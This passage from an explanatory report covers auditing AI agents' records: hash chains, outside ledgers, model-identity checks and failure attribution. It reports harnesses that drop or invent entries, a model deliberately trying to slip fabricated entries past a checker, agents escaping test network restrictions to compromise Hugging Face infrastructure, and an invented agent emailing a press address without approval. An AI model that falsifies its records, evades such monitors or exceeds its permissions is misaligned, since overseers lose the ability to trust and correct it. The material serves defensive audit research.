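If each step adds 1,000 tokens and its record repeats all the earlier messages, a 100-step run produces about 5 million tokens of log, of which only 100,000 are new. Saving each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids the repetition. Too many small entries can also be a problem. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry changed how it records chats after separate events for each message made long conversations hard to search.

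A reasonable compromise is to keep two records. The first would have a short entry for every relevant action, with the recipient, hashes, approval, result and versions. The firm could keep it for as long as a dispute is likely, since it contains little of the clients' information. The second would hold full messages and files, and the firm would restrict access to it more tightly and delete it much sooner. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that independent records contain only the fields needed to decide whether a claim is true.

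This approach works best for rules the firm already has. If a client asks in two years whether the agent read a particular paragraph, the small entries will show only that it opened the file. The firm should decide in advance which questions it is willing to leave unanswered, and tell clients which ones before they hand over their papers.

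## Whether the record is true and complete

Suppose the law firm gives its client's auditor a short record of what the document agent did, with all the fields the firm's rules require. The auditor still has to decide whether to believe it. A seal (a hash chain or a signature) can help show the record's integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. A seal can't show that the entries were true when written, or that the record is complete, meaning that it contains every action of the kind in question. To check either, the auditor needs another party's account of the same run.

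### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from an agreed value, which is a row of 64 zeros in the open-source recorder *halo-record*.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 0.

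| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Read file 14 | 31 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 014 |
| Emailed recipient 52 | 31 × 14 + 52 = 486 | 486 |
| Saved file 23 | 31 × 486 + 23 = 15,089 | 089 |

If someone at the firm changes recipient 52 to recipient 71, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 505 for that entry, but the log still has 486, so the check fails. If the person also changes 486 to 505, the check fails at the next entry, where the log has 089 but the hash should now be 678.

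However, the person can recalculate that hash too. The rebuilt chain of 014, 505 and 678 is consistent, so an auditor who sees only this version will find nothing wrong. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the remaining two still match.

The remedy is a checkpoint held by another party. If the firm had sent the client the note "3 entries, last hash 089" on the evening of the run, the rebuilt chain would not match it. The note contains nothing about the files or the recipient, so it is safe to share. With the toy function, the person could easily find a different log that also ends in 089, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

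A checkpoint protects only what was in the log when the other party received the checkpoint. If someone rewrites the log before the checkpoint goes out, the checkpoint will match the rewritten version.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and witnesses

A signature is a code that someone computes from the log with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It makes the log hard for an outsider to forge and hard for the firm to disown, but the firm has the key and can still sign a rebuilt chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that includes hash chains and makes signatures optional.

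A Merkle tree lets an auditor verify one entry without seeing the others. Software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of eight, a firm needs to supply only three other hashes. A law firm could therefore show an auditor one email without disclosing the rest of the matter.

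Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these techniques. Their recorder puts events into a hash chain and groups them into batches, each with a Merkle root M_t. It then links each batch to the one before:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two values before hashing them. The recorder publishes only R_t, on a public blockchain that the firm can't edit. The recorder can encrypt each event's content under a separate key, so the firm can let an auditor read three events, for example, without revealing the others.

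The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later event depended on it. Adding Merkle trees exposed both. Neither technique could expose a fork, in which the firm shows one history to its client and another to its insurer, because each version is consistent on its own. The published values exposed all ten forks.

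The median delay was about 48 microseconds per event, and the researchers estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. At one event per second, batches of that size would leave up to 100 seconds of recent events without outside protection. A blockchain makes most sense when the parties can't agree on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a firm and a client who have already chosen an auditor may do better with an ordinary timestamping service.

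Halo-record has a simpler design, in which an outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that without this witness, a vendor that holds its own chain could delete an embarrassing day and reseal the rest. The customer must have reason to trust the witness, and the developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund the project by running a witness service.

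The witness can reveal the removal of records it has already counted, but not actions the recorder never wrote down, because those were never counted. The project's page therefore goes too far when it presents the witness as proof of completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and list completeness as something their system doesn't try to provide.

### Records that are wrong from the start

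In their invented law-firm case, Zhao and colleagues describe an agent's log that has a valid hash chain and a valid signature. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Rechecking the hash chain and signature won't settle which happened, because an entry that was never written has no hash to check.

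In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on working software. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

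The researchers also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only logs that they wrote themselves, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgments, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. People reviewed only the disputed one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

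Records can also lose content without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked tool calls that the model had requested, with 37 of 412 calls (9%) missing overall. In most of these cases, the model had sent several calls in one reply or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. SWE-agent rejected the calls and sent the model the reason, but saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection.

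Refused calls have no effect on the outside world, so these gaps are less serious than omitting a sent email would be. But auditors need to see failed attempts too, and the records gave no sign that anything was missing. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar problem. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without recording the file in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this could happen by accident, or a user could cause it deliberately to hide something. Another researcher had disclosed the fault about a year earlier.

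Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman says Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that in a test after the fix, the log included the files Copilot had consulted.

Korman concludes that organizations that used Copilot before the fix probably have incorrect logs. This is plausible, since he came across the fault while testing something else, but no one has published a count of the missing entries. The audit log is designed to record a file that Copilot opens as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access, so customers seem to have had no second entry that could have exposed the gap.

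### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and a panel of volunteers could tell when a record was wrong. The records came from 140 runs, in which five harnesses each attempted fourteen coding tasks twice. With the records, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

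The researchers then made one change to each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing an item. They refined their method until a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both copies side by side. In the actual test, each reader saw one copy at a time:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
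| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only because it flagged harnesses so readily, including two in every five honest ones. People were worse than every model at finding alterations, but they raised fewer false alarms than Gemini or DeepSeek.

Omissions were particularly hard to notice. The researchers returned to the records that aider had falsified and asked two of the models whether each was a faithful account of the run. Sonnet answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 and for 11 of 14 honest ones. The models were much better at spotting the invented statement about the tests, which Sonnet flagged all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times. But when asked only what had happened, Sonnet repeated the statement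 as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label how well supported each passage was. The researchers counted a passage as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it includes tool results that the harness itself had saved.

| Reader | Share it called corroborated | Share that was corroborated |
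|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |

The gaps range from 18 to 55 percentage points. The researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Sonnet on runs by GPT-5.5, and the actual gap was 30. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from outside the harness. That share was bound to be low because the readers had just two documents from outside it: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code afterwards.

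This is a practical problem for any firm that uses a model to review its agents' logs. The model may well find the right answer, but the firm can put little trust in its assurance that the evidence supports that answer.

### Keeping a ledger outside the harness

Whatever a harness writes in its record, it has to exchange messages with the model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded both kinds of activity from outside. Their method works as follows:

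1. Every message between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, a program that copies the message into a separate log called the ledger.
2. Other software records every process that starts and every file that changes. In later tests it also recorded exit codes, the numbers with which programs report success or failure.
3. The ledger accepts only new entries, links them in a hash chain and gets timestamps from a public service.
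4. After the run, software splits the ledger and the harness's record into comparable units, such as one piece of model text, one set of tool arguments or one tool result.
5. The software looks for units that are in the ledger but not in the record. The harness left these out.
6. It then looks for units that are in the record but not in the ledger. The harness invented or rewrote these.

If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the record, the two checks are:

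omissions = L \ R

fabrications and rewrites = R \ L

If the document agent's harness dropped the model's request to email a press address, that request would be in L but not in R. If the harness instead added "The lawyer confirmed the recipient", which the model never wrote, that sentence would be in R but not in L.

A harness can legitimately write text that the ledger lacks. For example, it may save the result of the last tool call without sending it back to the model. The software therefore needs a short list of exemptions for each record format, and drawing up that list was the least reliable part of the method.

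### Results of the comparison

The researchers tested the method under increasingly realistic conditions. In the table, the false alarms come from the check for fabrications and rewrites, which the researchers call the reverse check.

| Records | Falsehoods found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by aider during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| From DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after more exemptions |
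| From GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| From GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms would be a serious problem in an audit because they affected almost a third of the honest records. Most occurred because the harness had never sent the final tool result back to the model. The researchers had already allowed for this in one record format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the records, so the later figure of 1 false alarm in 115 honest records is too favorable.

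They then froze every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, so the result of 64 out of 66, with no false alarms, is the most convincing in the study. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. To check that the rules weren't simply too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of different runs, and the software flagged all 199.

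The last row of the table is a little weaker. For one harness, the scoring script could not read the record format properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. The researchers corrected the script after seeing the results, and it then found all 8.

### An attacker, a lying harness and the provider's copies

In a further test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and tried to add one undetected fabrication to each of 100 records. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated genuine text from the same run, because it tested only whether the text had ever occurred. This gap would be dangerous for a law firm, because a harness could copy "The lawyer has approved this email" from one email to another.

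After the first 50 attempts, the researchers tightened the rule on repeated text by changing one line. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the change. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original check had not flagged.

A harness can also give the model false information, which the ledger then records. The researchers altered a harness so that it reported failed tests as passed to both the model and the record, which it did in 11 of 14 runs. The ledger's copy of the messages didn't reveal the false reports, but the exit codes showed that tests had failed in all 11 runs, and there were no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The result is a good reason to record what happens in the environment as well as what the model reads and writes.

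The operator who runs the ledger could still rewrite it, but the model's provider has its own copies of the calls, which the operator can't change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so an auditor can't count on getting a full set.

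### Limits of a second writer

Dai and colleagues tested five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator. Longer work with email, calendars and several agents would probably need new exemptions, and each exemption could hide a discrepancy. The method also has known blind spots. The reverse check doesn't read the prompts that a harness writes, and if a harness changes the final tool result, the ledger has only an exit code to compare with it.

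A second writer also records only what reaches it. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the harness could connect to the network only through the proxy, and no attempt to connect another way succeeded. A document agent on an ordinary office computer might have several other ways to connect.

Software has to compare the ledger with the harness's record, because giving both to a reader is not enough either. When the model examiners received the ledger along with the record, their rate of naming the fault changed by two points or less on the main set of runs.

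Like any full log, the ledger would be a second archive of clients' secrets. In the study, it also took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough. The firm's mail gateway is a simpler second writer for checking who received an email. A client who distrusts the whole firm, including its IT staff, could ask for regular checkpoints of the gateway's log or compare that log with what outside counsel's mail server received.

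### Running a step again

An auditor may also want to confirm a recorded step by repeating it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines replay as re-running or re-evaluating a decision with the same recorded inputs. Replay works well for ordinary code. Given the recorded recipient, approval and policy version, the firm's policy check should return the same decision about the email as it did in March. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the record or the software.

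Replay can't show that the recorded inputs were true. If the harness recorded the wrong recipient for an email, replaying the policy check will give the correct result for the recorded recipient rather than the actual one.

When replaying a step that involves a model, it is usually better to reuse the saved output than to run the model again. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a system for agents that develop trading strategies. The system replays a decision by taking the model's proposal from the record and rerunning the validation and the tests on historical prices. This reproduced the decisions in all 44 records when the files were organized by stage and linked to one another. Without that organization, the same files were not enough to replay any of them. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) also argues that tracing a result doesn't require the model to produce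 the same output again if the record includes the inputs, tool interactions, checks and resulting state.

### Why a model gives different answers

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random. An engineer can remove this randomness by always choosing the most likely token or by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Even then, the output may vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model that always chose the most likely token gave 80 different outputs to 1,000 identical requests.

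The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In the number format most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers running language models process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities a model computes for the law firm.

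These small differences matter mainly when more than one next token is plausible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of hardware and found a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds likewise produced only occasional differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text.

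When the document agent is rerun, it will very probably choose the same address if that address was far more likely than any other, but it may choose differently if two were about equally likely. The close calls that an auditor most wants to check are therefore the hardest to reproduce, and a single different token can change every later step.

Engineers can eliminate the variation with enough control over the hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service designed to give identical output whenever the model, hardware type, prompt, seed and settings are the same. Two parties could then settle a dispute by running the request again and comparing the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real services often use mixed hardware and software, so verifiers generally have to allow for small differences.

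### What can prove which model ran

The model name in a log entry is only a claim by whoever wrote the log. Some services resell access to many companies' models, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of such services switching customers to other models without telling them. An honest provider can also run the right model incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions.

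Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the text of an answer against the claimed model:

1. The provider generates the answer with a seed that the verifier also knows.
2. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the claimed model on the same prompt and answer. For each position in the answer, this gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ_i.
3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers g_i that the provider should have used, and adds them to the scores. T is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow.

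   z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

4. The verifier finds the token with the highest total, t̂, and compares it with the provider's token, t*.

   δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

If the two tokens are the same, δ is 0. If the verifier's token has a total of 8.3 and the provider's has 8.2, rounding could explain the difference of 0.1, but a difference of 5 would be suspicious. One token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from runs it trusts.

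More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had used a compressed version of the model. This is strong evidence, but the verifier needs the model's weights, so only the provider or an auditor with white-box access can verify a closed model this way.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe two alternatives. A provider can send compact fingerprints of the model's activations, and with their version, two tokens were enough to detect the compressed model. However, fingerprints show only that the activations match the text, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the model on it and send fingerprints that pass the check. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, give the strongest guarantee, but they were far too slow in the systems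 the researchers reviewed. Generating a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, plus about 23 days of preparatory computation.

Customers who have only the output can use statistical tests to detect whether a service has substituted a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a service answered a tenth of its requests with a different model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *AgentProv* (2026) uses an agent's choices of tools instead of its text, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models it compared.

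These tests can still accuse an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that most of them, including AgentProv, compare a service with one reference configuration, so a new system prompt can look like a new model. A dishonest provider can also train a weaker model to imitate the expected pattern, according to work cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

A statistical test judges a service over many requests at the time of the test, so an auditor can't tell from a pass in September which model chose the recipient of an email in March. To check that choice, the firm would have needed to save the exact prompt, output, settings and seed, and someone with the model's weights would have to check the saved output against the model. With a closed model, the firm will usually have to trust the provider's statement about which model it used.

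## What an auditor can conclude from the evidence

Auditors use an agent's records to diagnose failures and to check claims. If the document agent produced a bad summary, the firm may want to know which step went wrong. The auditor already knows that the run failed and assumes the record is accurate. If the firm tells its clients that a person approves every external email, a client may want to know whether that is true. Nobody yet knows whether anything went wrong, and the record may be false or incomplete. The quality of a summary doesn't show whether anyone approved it, since the agent could send a useless summary with a valid approval or an excellent one without any.

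### Finding the step that went wrong

The best-known benchmark for the first job is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It has 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts marked the decisive step, meaning the earliest error that caused the wrong final answer, and the agent responsible for it. A model reads the record and has to name both. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. It is easier to score well on agent accuracy because one agent may act at many steps.

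Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models on short runs, which average 9 steps, and long runs, which average 29:

| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
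| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Judging by the percentages, the test used about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one run on the long ones. A guess that is right half the time is useful to an engineer debugging an agent, since checking it may take only a minute, but it is a poor basis for telling a client which step leaked a document.

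Later steps often look worse than the step that caused the trouble. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts instead of the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Their method, SOAP, first scores each step from an open-weight model's activations. It then uses the model's attention, a rough measure of how much a later step draws on an earlier one, to attribute suspicious later steps to the steps they relied on. With a small Qwen model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones. These results are close to those of the commercial models, although the test runs may have differed.

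Small models' activations also seem to contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. With every prompting method Zheng and colleagues tried, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs, but a probe trained on its activations found the step in 47.6%. Such a probe requires the model's weights and a set of failed runs with known causes, and a law firm using a closed model would have neither.

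The other main benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), has 148 records containing 841 errors, and tests whether a model can both find the errors and name their types. The best model in 2025 scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.6% and 1.4% for GPT-5.4 when it read each record whole, and 61.6% and 63.8% when it judged the steps one by one and software combined the verdicts. The improvement is plausible, since about a fifth of the coding records were too long for GPT-5.4's context. But the researchers work for Deepchecks, a vendor, and were testing its own framework. Their scores also measure what share of the errors the model reported were correct, so a model that missed many errors could still score well.

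Results on newer benchmarks from 2026 vary with the kind of work and the definition of a correct answer:

- In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 found the first error in a research agent's run 14.9% of the time.
- On coding agents' runs, three models reached an F1 of 46% to 48% in *CodeTracer* (2026).
- *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) accepts the critical step or any of the three steps before it. On that basis, seven models averaged between 40% and 44% over seven benchmarks.

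The method in *FALAT* (2026) identified the exact step in 29.1% of Who&When's long runs, and its wrong answers were usually close to the right step. An auditor can therefore use a model to choose which part of a long record to read first.

### When there is no single faulty step

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts separately marked the faulty steps in 289 records and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators worked separately, and their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models judged 1,496 failed runs, and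 all three agreed on 766.

In's group concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse than they are, which is probably true. But if competent people would choose different steps as the cause, an auditor's report that names only one overstates the evidence. It would be better to list the candidate steps and explain what the agent should have done at each.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a simulated customer-service agent. For each run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person while success was still possible, and Naagarajan and Streif marked that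 point instead.

That convention makes some scores almost meaningless. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. They therefore recommend reporting a method's lift, L, which is its accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only position:

L = Acc(method) − Acc(best positional rule)

On Who&When, the best positional rules are right on about 16% of short runs and 12% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol beats them by roughly 35 points on short runs and 13 on long ones, so it does use the record's contents, though much less effectively on long runs.

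### Rubrics and feature attribution

A reviewer can also check a run against a rubric, a list of questions such as whether the agent chose suitable tools. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to apply six such questions to 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and 33 runs of a web agent. GPT-5 was not given the outcomes of the runs. In the airline runs, mistakes in keeping track of the situation were 2.7 times as common in failures (52.6%) as in successes (19.4%).

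The researchers compared this with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They reduced each airline run to its six rubric results, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP, an attribution method. SHAP ranked the six questions by their influence on the predictions across all the runs, but it couldn't show what had gone wrong in a particular run. The rubric could show this because GPT-5 had judged the run's actual steps.

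The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. SHAP could not have found a faulty step, because the researchers had already reduced each run to six yes-or-no answers. They also didn't compare the rubric's findings with faulty steps that people had marked, so its accuracy is unknown. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes.

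In a real investigation, there can be so much text that auditors have to rely on AI models to analyze it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyze the transcripts and still doubted whether those models were describing the agents' behavior truthfully.

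### Four things to fix before checking a claim

For the second job, the auditor starts with a sentence such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out what has to happen to that sentence first. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
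3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these. The approach comes from accounting, where an auditor checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Setting the rule in advance also prevents either side from choosing a convenient one after seeing the records.

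In the invented law-firm case, the sentence becomes "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between March 1 and March 31, 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7." P-7 requires a person to approve a grant for the recipient and file before the agent sends the email. The records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

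This claim is much narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, so if the agent pasted a whole summary into the body of an email, that would not count against the firm in the audit. A client should read the rewritten claim and ask for a broader one if necessary.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one email it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every email it covers and that all of them complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

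### The document-agent case in five states

The case is constructed, so it illustrates the method without testing it. Zhao and colleagues take the March claim through five states of evidence:

| State | Evidence and who wrote it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's tool list and approval settings, from the firm's configuration | March claim undecidable |
| B | One email in three matching logs, from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway | This email complied |
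| C | A confirmation logged by the agent; a delivery logged by the gateway; no grant in the server's complete log | This email violated P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D | An agent's log entry that names no grant; the server's log for that hour is missing | This email undecidable |
| E | Three emails in the agent's signed log; four in the gateway's log; no grant for the fourth in the server's log | Fourth email undecidable |

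In state A, the auditor learns that the agent could email any domain, although its job involved one outside counsel, and that the firm had set up an approval step. The configuration contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, the email went to outside counsel as approved. The three logs record the same address and file, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of either. The March claim is still unresolved because the auditor has checked only one email.

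State C is the email to the press address. It has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no grant. A missing grant proves a violation only if the log is complete for the whole period when someone could have issued a grant. That period can't begin before the file existed, because a grant has to contain the file's hash.

The email in state D, `tx-31`, also has no grant in any surviving record, but reporting a violation here would be a mistake. The firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage, and the grant may have been in that hour. The agent's entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to other systems' records. The auditor should still report the lost log as a separate failure.

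In state E, the agent's signed log is intact but lists one fewer email than the gateway's. Because people may also use the agent's account, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email or whether the claim covers it. The firm could settle such questions in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

The email in state C contradicts the March claim, whatever happened in the other states. Without that email, states D and E would make the claim undecidable.

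### Same records, same verdict

Zhao and colleagues support this method with a short proof that compares two possible histories of the same March. In the first, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sent *c* without a grant and left *c* out of its log.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
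| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same thing in both histories, so any consistent rule must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". In symbols, if R(w) stands for the records that the auditor reads in history *w*:

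if R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, the verdict is undecidable in both

Three requirements follow from this argument.

Coverage comes from the pair in the table. The auditor can't support the claim if the agent could have sent another unapproved email without changing any record outside its control. The gateway's log solves this problem if every external email has to pass through the gateway.

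To verify that a person approved an email, an auditor needs a record from a system that the agent doesn't control. If only the agent's interface recorded the click on "confirm", the log would be the same whether the person or the agent clicked it. The record also has to include the recipient and the file, because otherwise the auditor can't rule out that the person approved a different email.

The pair in the table also shows why the auditor has to check completeness separately from integrity. Leaving out email *c* changes none of the entries the agent's side submitted, so their signatures, hash chain and checkpoints are valid in both histories. A hash chain also failed to reveal omissions in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

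By the same proof, one bad email can outweigh hundreds of good ones, because the claim is about every email. To show that the claim is false, the auditor needs only one confirmed email that matches no grant in a complete log. If the gateway delivered 400 emails in March and the auditor matches 399 to grants, the verdict depends on the last one. If the firm wants credit for the other 399, it should claim in advance that at least 99% of emails complied, which is a different claim with a different decision rule.

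State C shows that a complete log can do a firm more harm than an incomplete one. The gateway's log showed that the press email left from the shared account, but only the agent's own log showed that the agent had sent it. If the harness had dropped that entry, the email would have looked like the fourth email in state E, and the verdict on the claim would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Clients can reduce the incentive to leave out such entries by treating "undecidable" as a bad result. In this case, the incentive would disappear if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

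### If the second writer is wrong

The proof assumes that the agent's side may leave out actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, here the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's side can't change their records. Finally, it assumes that an approval under a person's account came from that person.

Each assumption can fail. The gateway might drop entries when it is overloaded, or record the wrong time. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot was missing entries long before a customer could have known. If someone left a computer unlocked, a colleague or a program could have approved a grant under Alvarez's name. In the invented case, the identity team and the IT department are independent of the team that runs the agent, but they work for the firm whose claim is under audit, so a client in a dispute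 with the firm may not find their independence very reassuring.

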